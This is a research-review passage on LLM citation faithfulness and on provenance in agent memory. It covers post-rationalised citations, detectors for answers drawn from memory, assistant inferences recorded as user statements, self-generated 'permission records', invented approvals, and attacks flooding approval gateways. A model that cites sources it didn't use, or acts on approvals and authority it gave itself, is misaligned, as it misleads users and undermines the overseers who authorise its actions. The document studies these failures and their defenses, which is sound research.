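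To test how a model's prior knowledge affects attribution scores, Trinh and colleagues trained models on some of the documents that they later supplied as context. After this training, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM for the same passages fell overall. When they used the scores to label each passage as new to the model or already in its weights, the best method was right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

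The underlying problem, Abbas and colleagues explain, is that removing a passage takes away support for every possible answer at once. It weakens the evidence for 1932 but adds none for any other answer. Changing the year to 1941 in both passages, like changing the delivery date, would make the documents conflict with the model's own knowledge, so its answer would have to follow one or the other.

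## Tests of whether the cited document was the real source

The first test for post-rationalised citations tried to move the citation without changing the facts in the documents. In December 2024, Wallat and colleagues argued that adding an irrelevant document shouldn't change which document a model cites if its answer stays the same. If a few copied words are enough to make the model cite the added document, it is probably matching words rather than tracking where its answer came from.

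### Planting the model's own words

They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The test has three steps:

1. The model answers a question from five Wikipedia passages and cites them.
2. The experimenters copy a short piece of the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answers again, and they check whether it now cites that passage for the same statement.

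Two words without context don't support a claim about penguins, so the model has no good reason to cite them. When the passage came from an unrelated question, Command R+ still cited it in 116 of 936 cases (12%).

The paper is better known for a larger figure, the "up to 57%" of citations that its abstract describes as unfaithful. That is the highest result from three versions of the test, and it comes from planting words in passages that the model had judged relevant but not cited. (For passages that it had cited for some other statement, the result was 55%.) Wallat and colleagues ran this version on 702 answers and counted only those in which the model repeated its statement, which happened 63% to 70% of the time. The 57% is therefore a share of some 440 to 490 answers that the experimenters had tampered with, and it doesn't measure how often the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful.

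The model may also cite relevant passages for legitimate reasons. Command R+ can attach several citations to one statement, so it may add a second passage while keeping the correct one. And if a passage already discusses the tallest penguins, the words "Emperor penguin" at its end could make it appear to support the answer.

### A control with nothing planted

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model couldn't add a second citation. They took the four consecutive words with the most letters in each sentence and planted them in another passage.

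In one case, researchers asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its context.

Their main improvement is a control that shows how often the model would have cited the passage anyway:

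- effect of planting = P(cites the passage, words planted) - P(cites the passage, nothing planted)

The second term is zero by design if the model didn't originally cite the passage for that sentence, because removing the four words restores the original input and, with randomness switched off, the model gives its original answer. Khan and Bhuyan had to measure the second term for passages from unrelated questions, and the model cited such a passage unprompted in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

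The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Because the researchers picked passages that the model already cited, it cited them somewhere in its answer 100% of the time without planting. After planting, the rate was 79% to 90%, which would look like an alarming failure without the control. When only citations for the sentence in question are counted, planting had an effect of 11 to 20 percentage points, though the samples were small on three of the four question sets.

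The table shows their main results, for relevant passages that the model hadn't cited for the sentence.

| Question set | Passages from | Citations that moved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

About one citation in seven is unfaithful on HAGRID and Natural Questions, and one in eleven on QAMPARI. The rate across these three Wikipedia-based sets is about one in eight, though Khan and Bhuyan describe it as about one in seven. They don't know why the rate is so much lower on RAGTruth, which has longer answers and takes its passages from the web. Either difference could matter, so a rate from a single question set is weak evidence about a model in general.

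### Training that rewards right answers

Developers now train search agents with reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer. Khan and Bhuyan tested three such agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all trained from the same Qwen model. If this training also taught the agents to cite their real sources, planted words should have changed fewer of their citations.

They found no such gain. The rates for Search-R1 and ReSearch were between 1.6 points lower and 4.3 points higher than the original model's, and none of these differences was statistically significant. R-Search was worse on all four sets, but only the 3-point difference on RAGTruth was significant. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about seven points, so a small improvement is still possible. This isn't surprising, because the reward depends on the answer, so an agent isn't penalized for citing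 the wrong passage.

However, the agents couldn't search in this test. They had to answer from five preselected passages, in a format they hadn't trained on. Search-R1 output "I don't know" for 52% of the QAMPARI questions, against 37% for the original model, so the comparison covers somewhat different questions for each model.

Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the planting test to training and penalising a model whenever its citation follows the planted words. A model could learn to avoid the penalty by choosing passages for their meaning instead of their wording. Its citations would then be correct more often, but not necessarily faithful.

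### What a moved citation shows

In the Ledger case, the cartoon passage can't explain why the model first named Ledger, because the model gave that answer before the copied words were added to the passage. Both times, the answer may have come from the article about Ledger, or from the model's training, since the casting is famous. The planting test can't distinguish between these explanations because it leaves the likely sources of the answer in place. It directly shows that copied words can change which passage a model cites.

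Khan and Bhuyan themselves raise a more charitable reading, that the model may have been following the prompt's instruction to answer only from the passages. After planting, the cartoon passage does contain "Heath Ledger plays the", following a mention of the Joker. The model may even have read the name there the second time, in which case the passage did influence the answer, though it supports that answer poorly. Khan and Bhuyan haven't checked by hand how often this reading fits.

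A citation that doesn't move is also weak evidence that the model used the cited document. A model that answers from memory and then cites the passage that best supports its answer would pass the test every time, although all its citations would be post-rationalised. The one-in-seven figure is therefore only the rate at which four copied words move a citation, and the share of unfaithful citations could be higher or lower.

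To find the source, an experimenter would have to change the name as well. Once the citation has moved, they could replace "Heath Ledger" with another actor in the article only, then in the cartoon passage only, and see which change affects the answer. If neither does, they could replace the name in both. If the model still answers "Heath Ledger", the name must have come from its weights.

### How one model decides to cite

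If models choose citations by matching words, their internal states should contain some trace of this. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for one in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that answers the question and once with a similarly built sentence about something else. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it had used it.

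They then copied internal states from the run with the relevant document into the other run, and measured how far this restored the citation:

- score = (patched - irrelevant) / (relevant - irrelevant)

Each term is the model's preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence in that run. A score of 0 means the copied state made no difference, and 1 means it fully restored the preference for citing.

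One of the most informative places was the word "Uganda" in the question, where swapping the model's state was enough to restore or break the citation even though the question is identical in both runs. The state there seems to record that the document mentions the same name. The state at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences, though we would expect it to be if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from there. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the decision to cite may come from a shortcut that runs in parallel to answering. They also found that signals from earlier in the text come together at the end of the answer, so the two processes are not completely separate.

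The researchers could also change the model's citing without changing its answers much. When they strengthened the components involved in citing by 20%, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had been missing. Weakening components removed nine of 13 unjustified citations. On harder questions with several documents, strengthening the same components raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%, a large relative gain, but the citations were still nearly always wrong. The components seem to control how readily the model cites more than how well it chooses what to cite.

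Name matching would explain why the model cites documents that contain planted words. But it was also a sensible strategy in this experiment, because a sentence about another country doesn't help answer a question about Uganda. A harder test would include a document such as "Uganda is a country in East Africa", which has the name but not the answer. If the model cites that document as the source for the answer "Kampala", it is relying on the name instead of checking whether the document supports the answer.

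### Changing a value in every passage

Abbas and colleagues tested where a model's claims came from. They took a number that appeared in both an answer and the passages, usually a year, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model now gave the false number, and from memory if it repeated the original. They discarded answers that gave neither number, and questions that contained the original number.

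In one test, researchers changed the release year of the first iPhone to 1967 in every passage. Qwen2.5-7B answered that Apple released it on June 29, 1967, which is false but consistent with the passages. In another, they changed the year of the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952. The model still gave the real year, 1977, and cited three passages for that answer.

| Model | Claims from memory | Rate |
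|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% |

Within the Qwen family, the larger models relied on memory more, although the differences among the three largest are uncertain. Llama relied on memory almost twice as often as the Qwen model of similar size, so size is not the only factor. The four largest models attached citations to between 89% and 100% of their claims from memory, about as often as to claims from the documents, so readers can't identify claims from memory by looking for missing citations.

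The rates depend heavily on how far the experimenters moved the date.

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that refuses to move an event by two centuries is showing good judgement, so the test partly measures how implausible the edit was. Abbas and colleagues regard the smallest change as the closest to a pure test of where claims come from. The rate also varied with the prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 5.4% with no example answers and 12.6% with four.

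The first version of the test had a flaw that raised this model's rate from 8.2% to 18.7%. It changed the year in the text of the passages but not in their titles, so a model could read the true year in a title and the test would count its answer as memory. Other experiments that swap facts in documents could easily have the same problem.

In a quarter of its cases, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen gave the false year, added the one from its training, and disputed the source. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the planted year, 2029, and warned that the dates looked too late. The table counts these answers as coming from the documents. Without them, the model's rate would be 20.0%. Such an answer is probably the best possible one for a user, since it shows that the document conflicts with the model's training.

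Qwen2.5-7B could give the year without any documents for 220 of the claims, but it still followed the edited passages for 191 of them. It answered from memory for 13.2% of these 220 claims, compared with 2.9% of the others.

### Detecting claims from memory

Editing the documents and asking again for every claim would take a lot of computation, and a user couldn't do it. Abbas and colleagues therefore tested whether methods that need less computation could identify the claims that came from the model's memory. They scored each method by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the method gives a random claim from memory a higher suspicion score than a random claim from the documents. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

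Entailment checkers did little better than guessing at telling whether the cited document was the real source, with an average AUC of 0.53 across four checkers and six models. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the passage supports the claim even though the answer didn't come from it.

With unedited documents, even a flawless checker would fail for the reason Abbas and colleagues give, but that reason can't explain this result. The experimenters had removed the true year from every passage, so no passage agreed with the claims from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claim's year for none of the 35 claims from memory and for 96.5% of the cited claims from the documents. A plain text search for the year would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The checkers did badly because they overlooked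 wrong years.

The table ranks all ten methods by their average over the six models.

| Method | What it examines | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence, with and without documents | The disputed value | 0.789 |
| Change in entropy, with and without documents | The disputed value | 0.788 |
| ConSens | The whole sentence, with and without documents | 0.699 |
| Sufficiency | Passages | 0.674 |
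| Change in the sentence's probability | The whole sentence, with and without documents | 0.669 |
| Leave-one-out, summed over passages | Passages | 0.615 |
| Leave-one-out, largest effect | Passages | 0.613 |
| Necessity | Passages | 0.594 |
| Entailment checker | Support for the claim | 0.514 |
| TrustMargin | Preference for memory or documents | 0.462 |

The two best methods are practically tied, and both use only the disputed value. ContextCite, which Abbas and colleagues ran separately on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.507. Of these methods, only their own entropy measure was designed for this purpose.

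The top scores are also somewhat inflated, because the experimenters identified the edited number for the methods. When the entropy measure had to search all the numbers in an answer, its AUC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67. On claims this model had already learned, where detection matters most, the measure's AUC was only 0.65.

An AUC of 0.79 sounds useful, but most flags would still be wrong. Suppose that 8% of claims come from memory, roughly the rate for Qwen2.5-7B. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.79 corresponds to a d' of about 1.1. A detector that good could, for example, catch 70% of the claims from memory (its sensitivity) and correctly pass 73% of the others (its specificity). The share of its flags that are right, called precision, would then be:

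- precision = (0.08 × 0.70) / (0.08 × 0.70 + 0.92 × 0.27) = 0.18

If 80 of 1,000 claims came from memory, the detector would flag 304 claims, and 248 of those would be false alarms. With a stricter threshold, it could catch only 16 of the 80 and wrongly flag 2.4% of the rest, so 42% of its flags would be correct. For half its flags to be correct while it still caught 70% of the claims from memory, it could wrongly flag only about 6% of the rest. That would take a d' (a measure of how well the detector separates the two kinds of claim) of about 2.1.

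The real detector behaved much like this. Its precision never exceeded 45% on any of the six models. Flagging is worthwhile only if precision is above 1/(1 + c), where c is how many times worse it is to miss a claim from memory than to raise a false alarm. If the two mistakes are equally bad, precision must be above 50%, so the detector does more harm than good. At a precision of 18%, a miss has to be at least 4.4 times as bad as a false alarm for flagging to be worthwhile. That might be true of a drug dose, where a needless check takes a minute and a false source could mislead a doctor.

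### A detector modelled on human reality monitoring

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, borrowed the idea of reality monitoring from psychology for a detector that reads a model's internal states. They call it computational reality monitoring. The method runs the model with a document and again without it, and records the state at the last token in each layer. It then calculates a score for each layer:

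- score = (state with the document - state without it) · v

The vector v is the direction along which these differences vary most across a set of 100 examples, so the score measures how far the document moved the state in that direction. A simple classifier, trained on labelled examples, combines the scores from 10 to 23 layers to predict whether the document was in the model's training data.

Across nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.71 to 0.95. Standard methods that use only the probability of the document's text reached 0.55 to 0.60. (An AUC of 0.95 doesn't mean that the classifier is right 95% of the time.)

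Even a perfect classifier of this kind wouldn't show which source an answer used. A model may answer from the supplied document even if it also saw that document in training, and it may know the fact from elsewhere even if the document is new to it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that exposure in training makes an answer from memory possible. Reality monitoring in humans concerns the origin of a particular memory, so the name overstates what the method can do.

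The classifier may not be detecting exposure. In the main experiment, the "seen" passages came from Wikipedia before March 2017 and the "unseen" ones from after February 2018. Newer passages mention newer people and events, so the classifier may have learned to separate old text from new instead. Some of the labels may also be wrong, because Llama 3.1 has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 and could have seen many of the "unseen" passages.

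Yu and colleagues tried to rule out differences in topic by matching each seen passage with the most similar unseen one. The AUC changed by no more than 0.06 on the three models they checked. But the matched passages still came from different periods, and their average similarity was only 0.51, compared with 0.32 for random pairs. When they shuffled the labels, the AUC dropped to 0.5, which shows that the classifier had found a real difference between the groups but doesn't show what that difference was.

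On another dataset, MIMIR, the method did about as well as chance, with an AUC of 0.48 to 0.55. Yu and colleagues argue that the effect of exposure is hidden because MIMIR's seen and unseen texts come from different collections. This is hard to accept, because the classifier can use any difference between the groups, so a difference between collections should make them easier to separate. Even if the models had seen both groups, which is possible because Wikipedia is common training material, the classifier should still have picked up the difference between collections.

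The failure suggests that the method may need a giveaway such as the date, but doesn't prove this. The method also worked on a set of books, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.97, which counts against the date explanation if the seen and unseen books are of similar age. A cleaner test would use a model with public training data, such as OLMo, and compare documents from the same month that its developers had included or left out at random. The test should also include a classifier trained on word counts alone. If that classifier separates the included and excluded documents just as well, the internal states aren't needed to explain the result.

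### Invented documents and larger models

A model could also rely on memory without repeating a memorised fact, by reasoning better about subjects it knows. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemoReason* with 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous subjects and 12 questions about each. They made ten invented versions of each text by replacing its names, dates and numbers but keeping its logic intact, so that casualties still add up and events stay in order. If a model works only from the text, it should do equally well on the original and invented versions.

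All nine models did worse on the invented texts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. The largest drop was 15.7 points, for a small OLMo model on one type of question. (This has nothing to do with the 15.7% that Abbas and colleagues found for Llama.)

But the models rarely answered with the real fact. When they answered a reasoning question about an invented text incorrectly, their answer matched the original text's only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. Familiarity seems to help models work with a text in some less direct way, which Tighidet and colleagues haven't identified.

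This doesn't contradict the higher rates that Abbas and colleagues found. A model given a text that places the iPhone in 1967 can still recognise the iPhone and recall the true year. A text in which every name is invented gives it much less to recognise. Tighidet and colleagues also tried replacing only some of the names and numbers. Accuracy fell until about half were invented and then partly recovered, which suggests that combining familiar names with wrong facts causes a separate difficulty.

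Some questions asked for information that wasn't in the text. Two of the nine models more often said that the answer was missing when the subject was invented than when it was real, one did the opposite, and six showed no clear difference. One would expect the first pattern, because models can fill such gaps from memory when the subject is real.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the only frontier model in any of these studies, and newer models have since overtaken it. Tighidet and colleagues also didn't ask for citations. The citation tests used Command R+, from 2024, and open models with at most 14 billion parameters. Their rates may not hold for current assistants, and it isn't clear whether they would be higher or lower. Larger Qwen models answered from memory more often, but the largest also noticed many of the edits.

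Planting and value substitution would both work on closed models, since they only require editing the documents and asking again. An experimenter could supply documents through a provider's own citation feature, change a date by two to five years in the text and titles, and compare the answers. Answers that object to the edited date should have their own category, because a strong model will probably object often. Answers that keep the original date without citing a document for it should also have their own category. Wallat and colleagues argue that a faithful model answering from memory should leave out the citation or name itself as the source, so these answers would pass the test.

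## Keeping source labels attached to stored text

An assistant that keeps notes on its users can lose track of where its information came from long before it answers a question, whereas the experimenters in the citation tests knew the source of every passage. For example, a user asks an assistant to order a lentil curry for lunch. The assistant infers that the user is vegetarian and saves the note "user is vegetarian". Three weeks later, the user asks for a restaurant, the harness retrieves the note, and the assistant writes "since you told me you're vegetarian", even though the user had only ordered a curry.

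The source was still clear when the assistant saved the note, because the order was in a user message and the inference was in the assistant's own text. But the saved sentence doesn't show who said it or whether any of it was uncertain, so even a model that reads its context perfectly can't recover that information. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) distinguishes what a system has seen about a user from what it has concluded, and argues that users should be able to trace both back to particular messages.

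### How often memory writing drops the source

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of source labels with 350 pairs of conversation histories. In one history of each pair, the user states a claim. In the other, the same claim comes from another source, such as a tool or the assistant, and the user never accepts it. There are seven types of pair, including one that tests whether an assistant's suggestion is recorded as a user's decision. Seven models turned the histories into memories under seven sets of instructions, most adapted from existing memory tools such as Mem0 and Letta.

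In 48 of the 49 combinations, some memories of claims the user hadn't made implied more authority than the source had. The last combination avoided this error only because it saved none of those claims. On average, the models made the error with 17.8% of these claims and left out another 74%, so about two thirds of the claims they kept lost their source. When the instructions required models to keep the claim, that share was 67%. It fell to 12% when models also had to record the speaker, any uncertainty and whether the user had agreed.

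An agent's own log can cause the same confusion. In a test reported in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026), researchers fed an agent's log lines back into the history a model used to write its memory. The model created 171 permission records that cited only those lines, compared with 4 when the researchers inserted neutral text. The main harm in this test was that the agent did less of the work it was allowed to do. The rate of legitimate actions ended 14.3 percentage points lower than with neutral text, while unauthorised actions rose by less than three points.

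### What summaries do to labels

Labels can also disappear when compaction replaces a long conversation with a summary. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), Codex shows users a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate. For example, the first summary could drop the word "probably" from the model's guess, and the second could then list that guess as one of a customer's requirements.

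Whether a summary preserves source labels depends largely on the instructions in its prompt. The Anthropic prompt printed in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) covers the state of the work, next steps and lessons learned, but not who said what. OpenClaw's prompt, printed in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), instructs the model to attribute facts, preferences and decisions to the person who sent them. That rule is meant to distinguish between human senders, so the summary may still attribute an assistant's inference to a user as a fact.

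Miao, Zhu and Jiang (2026) found in *Provenance Loss and Repair in Multilingual Compaction* that grammar can hide whether a user stated an attribute or a model guessed it. For example, if Taylor Lin writes "I was exhausted" in English, a Spanish note must use either "agotado" (masculine) or "agotada" (feminine), so the note can be the same whether Taylor stated a gender or the model guessed one. Mandarin requires similar choices about relatives, such as whether a brother is older or younger. Five open models recovered 90% of the attributes that users had stated when they had the original message, but only 34% when they had just the note, because they often took the word expressing the attribute for routine grammar.

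The repair is a convention in which the model writing the note uses a double form, such as "agotado/a", when the user left the matter open, and the model reading the note treats a single form as a stated fact. Before the original message is deleted, a check compares how much it raises the probability of each form and replaces an unsupported single form with the double one. F1, the combined score for precision and recall, rose by 9 to 53 points on direct questions. But the smallest model often broke the convention when writing. In 27% of cases, up from 2.3%, it then asserted an attribute that nobody had stated, because it was instructed to treat the single forms in its own faulty notes as fact.

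### A memory record

The lunch order needs two entries, because the order and the inference have different authors.

| Field | Entry 41 | Entry 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | User | Assistant |
| Date | 3 March 2026 | 3 March 2026 |
| Exact words | "Order me the lentil curry" | "The user may be vegetarian" |
| Kind | Statement | Inference |
| Derived from | The user's message | Entry 41 |

If the user later mentions that the curry was for a colleague, the harness can follow the link from entry 41 and withdraw entry 42. With only the bare note, the harness would have no link between the two.

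The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, publishes PROV, a general model for such records. *PROV-AGENT* (2025), which extends PROV to log AI agents, explains PROV's three core classes: entities (data), activities (processes) and agents (the people or software responsible). Here the message and the two entries are entities, drawing the inference is an activity, and the user and the assistant are agents. PROV can therefore record that the assistant derived entry 42 from entry 41.

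PROV alone doesn't distinguish a statement from an inference. *LLMography* (2026) points out that general provenance models also don't specify how to represent corrections or suggestions that a user accepted. An inference deserves more trust once the user has confirmed it, even though the assistant wrote it first. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends that each memory also carry the operation that produced it, a confidence level and a history of updates.

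### Systems that store these fields

Several recent memory systems keep much of this information. *EvoMemState* (2026) gives each memory a type, time, source, parent reference and confidence. *Eywa* (2026) keeps the original evidence unchanged and checks each extracted claim against it. This check can show that the evidence supports a claim, but not that the claim is true.

*Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) describes a system that keeps an origin, a creation time and a pointer to the evidence alongside stored text. The possible origins include "dialogue" and "infer", a distinction the vegetarian note lacks. The system scored 95.6% on LongMemEval, a test of memory for long conversations, 0.73 points above the best earlier result. The system also combines three kinds of memory and three searches, so the gain can't be credited to the source fields.

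*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the 1993 source-monitoring framework. Its system, MEMIR, stores verbatim passages separately from claims and links every claim to at least one passage. Only claims can serve as facts in an answer. On BEAM-100K, which uses 100,000-token conversations, MEMIR scored 48.3 against 40.7 for the next best system. On questions that the model should decline to answer, it scored 37.5 against 25.0. These benchmarks grade answers, so they don't measure how often the system would attribute its own inference to the user. A link to a passage doesn't show whether the user stated the claim either, since the system could infer "the user is vegetarian" from a lunch order and link the claim to that order.

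How a model writes the fields affects whether they survive a summary. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 claims in two ways, once with the source and certainty in labelled fields and once with both in brackets after the claim. A model then had to shorten eight notes to 25 or 12 words. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the claim's standing in 30% of cases with fields and 14% with brackets, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it in 56% and 41%. Longer bracketed text did no better. Even with fields, the models often lost the information, so a harness would do better to keep the fields outside the text that the model shortens.

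### Whether the model heeds the label

Zhan and colleagues also tested what models do with a stored claim. Taking an action, such as updating a profile, was correct only if the user had made the claim. The table gives the averages for seven models, and d' was calculated for this report. A hit is acting on a claim that the user made, and a false alarm is acting on one that the user didn't make.

| What the model saw | Acted, user had said it | Acted, user hadn't | d' |
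|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 49.4% | 50.3% | -0.02 |
| The claim and a warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.1% | 26.2% | 0.00 |
| The claim, worded with its source | 53.6% | 40.5% | 0.33 |
| The claim and an authority label | 53.9% | 5.8% | 1.67 |
| The claim, worded with its source, and an authority label | 53.9% | 2.7% | 2.02 |

The warning made models act less often but no more selectively. Models still took 40.5% of the forbidden actions when wording such as "the assistant suggested" gave them the information they needed. The authority label worked much better, probably because it also specifies what the agent may do with the claim. A developer who wants the vegetarian note handled properly may therefore need to store "ask before relying on this" as well as "inference".

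In a full pipeline, a model picked the message that supported each memory, and a fixed rule turned that message's role into an authority label. Forbidden actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, while successful permitted actions stayed at about 140. The true rate of forbidden actions could still be around 1%. Errors in the transcript also carry over into the labels. If a harness had recorded an invented approval as a user message, the rule would have marked it as authorised.

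Better attribution doesn't guarantee better use of evidence. *MIRAGE* (2026) compared summary formats for an assistant that answers from earlier files. Attaching a source path to each fact raised Qwen3-VL-8B's attribution score from 79 to 95, but its score for grounding answers in the evidence rose only from 44 to 47. On the two other models, grounding got worse. A rewritten summary without per-fact citations reached an attribution score of 94, so the citations may have added almost nothing to attribution.

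### Source marks inside the model

A harness has the role of each message before the model reads it, and could pass it to the model in a form that text can't imitate. Role headers are made of ordinary tokens, which *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) describes as forgeable. The paper adds that a token's position doesn't show who supplied it.

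*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds a mark to every token. A model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before the first layer. The method adds a second list that depends only on the source:

- input = token embedding + source embedding

During training, the model learns four source embeddings, one each for system text, user text, data and its own output. The word "Friday" therefore enters the network differently when the user wrote it than when the model did. All tokens from one source get the same shift. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) extends the method so that the shift can also vary from token to token.

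*ASIDE* (2025) uses a fixed rotation instead. It leaves instruction embeddings unchanged, but splits each data embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (-b, a). A token's instruction and data embeddings have the same length and are at right angles, which should make them easy for later layers to distinguish.

Both methods are meant to stop models from following commands hidden in outside text, so success would not show that a model can distinguish its own earlier guess from a user's statement. The segment method does mark the model's output separately, whereas ASIDE has only two classes, instructions and data. The experiments that edited the self-index are somewhat encouraging because changing an internal mark changed which messages a model attributed to itself. But these marks depend on the label the harness supplies. A saved inference that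 returns through a tool would count as data unless the harness read the speaker field in the memory record and marked the text as the model's own.

### Removing earlier assistant turns

Another approach is to remove the model's own text. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced all earlier assistant messages in real conversations with a placeholder, and GPT-5 judged the new replies modestly worse than those written with the full history. When they instead replaced each message with a one-sentence summary, the replies were often better than with the full text. About 36% of follow-up messages could be answered without any history.

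In a separate count, a model judged that 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%) had carried over something unwanted from earlier answers, such as wrong code, an invented fact or an assumption the user had corrected. The researchers then replaced the earlier answers with random text of the same length, and the problem disappeared in every case they retested. The design partly guarantees this result, because random text contains no false claim about the topic to repeat. In one of these runs, GPT-5.2 treated the inserted text as its own, apologising for its "earlier replies" and calling them garbage.

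Removing the assistant's text fails when the user refers to something only the assistant wrote, such as a draft. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tests a more selective method called AC3. A second model first lists what the user wants, using only the user's messages. It then checks the assistant's work against the list and, if it finds a problem, rebuilds the context around the list. The table shows results for tasks with different needs.

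| Task | Full history | Assistant turns removed | AC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries, details given bit by bit | 56.1% | 69.2% | 75.7% |
| Telephone support with tools, three models | 68–79% | 0% | 58–72% |

In the support task, removal also deleted the results of the agent's tool calls, so the agent repeated its lookups until it ran out of steps. AC3 avoided this failure but still did worse than keeping the full history.

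The checking model had to work without seeing the assistant's messages. In single trials, its accuracy fell from 80% to 40% in mathematics and from 53% to 11% in coding when it could read them while listing the user's requirements. Accuracy remained lower even when the model was told to use only what the user had stated, so the assistant's text still influenced it despite the role labels. A faithful summary didn't help either, because it preserved the errors.

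AC3 is also less precise than its description suggests. It removed 97.6% of planted false statements, but it usually removed true ones too. That would be acceptable for the vegetarian note, because the lunch order would remain in the user's own words.

### Finding the turn where the error entered

Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, try to remove only the mistaken interpretation. Their method, Loci, starts when a user rejects a proposal. It lists everything the user might want, estimates how likely each option is given the stored interpretations, and scores each interpretation:

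- score = total probability of the options that this interpretation rules out

Suppose an assistant has stored "vegetarian" and "near the office", and the user rejects the only restaurant that fits both. Of the three that remain, two are steakhouses near the office and one is vegetarian but far away. If all three are equally likely, "vegetarian" scores 0.67 and "near the office" scores 0.33. Loci deletes interpretations with high scores, asks the user about those with middling scores, and keeps those with low scores.

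In games of twenty questions where Llama 3.1 8B made its own errors, Loci took 8.1 further exchanges on average to reach the right answer, compared with 41.8 for starting over. In each of four domains, it took 46% to 79% fewer exchanges than the best competing method. When both methods always checked with the user, Loci also took 41% fewer exchanges than having Llama itself pick the likely mistakes.

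Loci needs a complete list of what the user could want, which is realistic for flights or hotels but not for most conversations. It also assumes that the user hasn't changed their mind. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) lets users fix errors themselves by correcting or deleting earlier turns instead of adding a correction at the end.

### Checking an approval against the log

Before an agent deletes something, the harness can check whether the user approved it. In *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (2026), the checker takes all security-critical details from records the harness made itself and blocks the call if it doesn't match them, so the agent's account of what the user said has no effect.

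Claude Code's auto mode has a related check, a classifier that decides whether the user authorised an action. By default, Claude Code asks before it runs commands, but people stop reading these requests carefully, so Anthropic built auto mode, according to its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed tool call but not the assistant's explanations, according to besthub.dev's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* It should therefore catch an approval that exists only in the assistant's text, but it could miss an invented approval that the harness has stored as a user message.

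*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) works through examples with three logs, written separately by the agent, the server and the mail gateway. One email passes the check because all three logs show the same recipient and content, and the server's log includes the user's approval. In another case, the agent's signed log is intact but lists three emails, while the gateway's lists four. Since people share the account, it's impossible to tell from the logs who sent the fourth. A logged confirmation proves only that someone confirmed under the user's account.

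*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) examined ten agent programs and found that none produces an approval record a third party can verify. The paper proposes a gateway that shows the user the exact action and has the user's phone sign it. Otherwise, an agent might describe the action in its own words, and the user would approve the description. When attackers flooded a simulated approver with requests, they still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time.

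### What a complete record leaves open

The table shows which of the four failures each remedy could address. Several entries are inferences from the design, because most of the studies tested something narrower.

| Remedy | Credits its own text to others | Credits a document with knowledge from the weights | Accepts inserted text as its own | Trusts its own text too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory record | Yes | No | If it records the real author | If the model heeds "inference" |
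| Source embeddings | If saved text keeps its mark | No | No | No |
| Removing assistant turns | Yes, for the removed text | No | Yes, by deleting it | Yes |
| Locating and repairing a turn | Partly | No | No | Yes, after a visible failure |
| Checking the log | Yes, for approvals | No | If it keeps the model's raw output | No |

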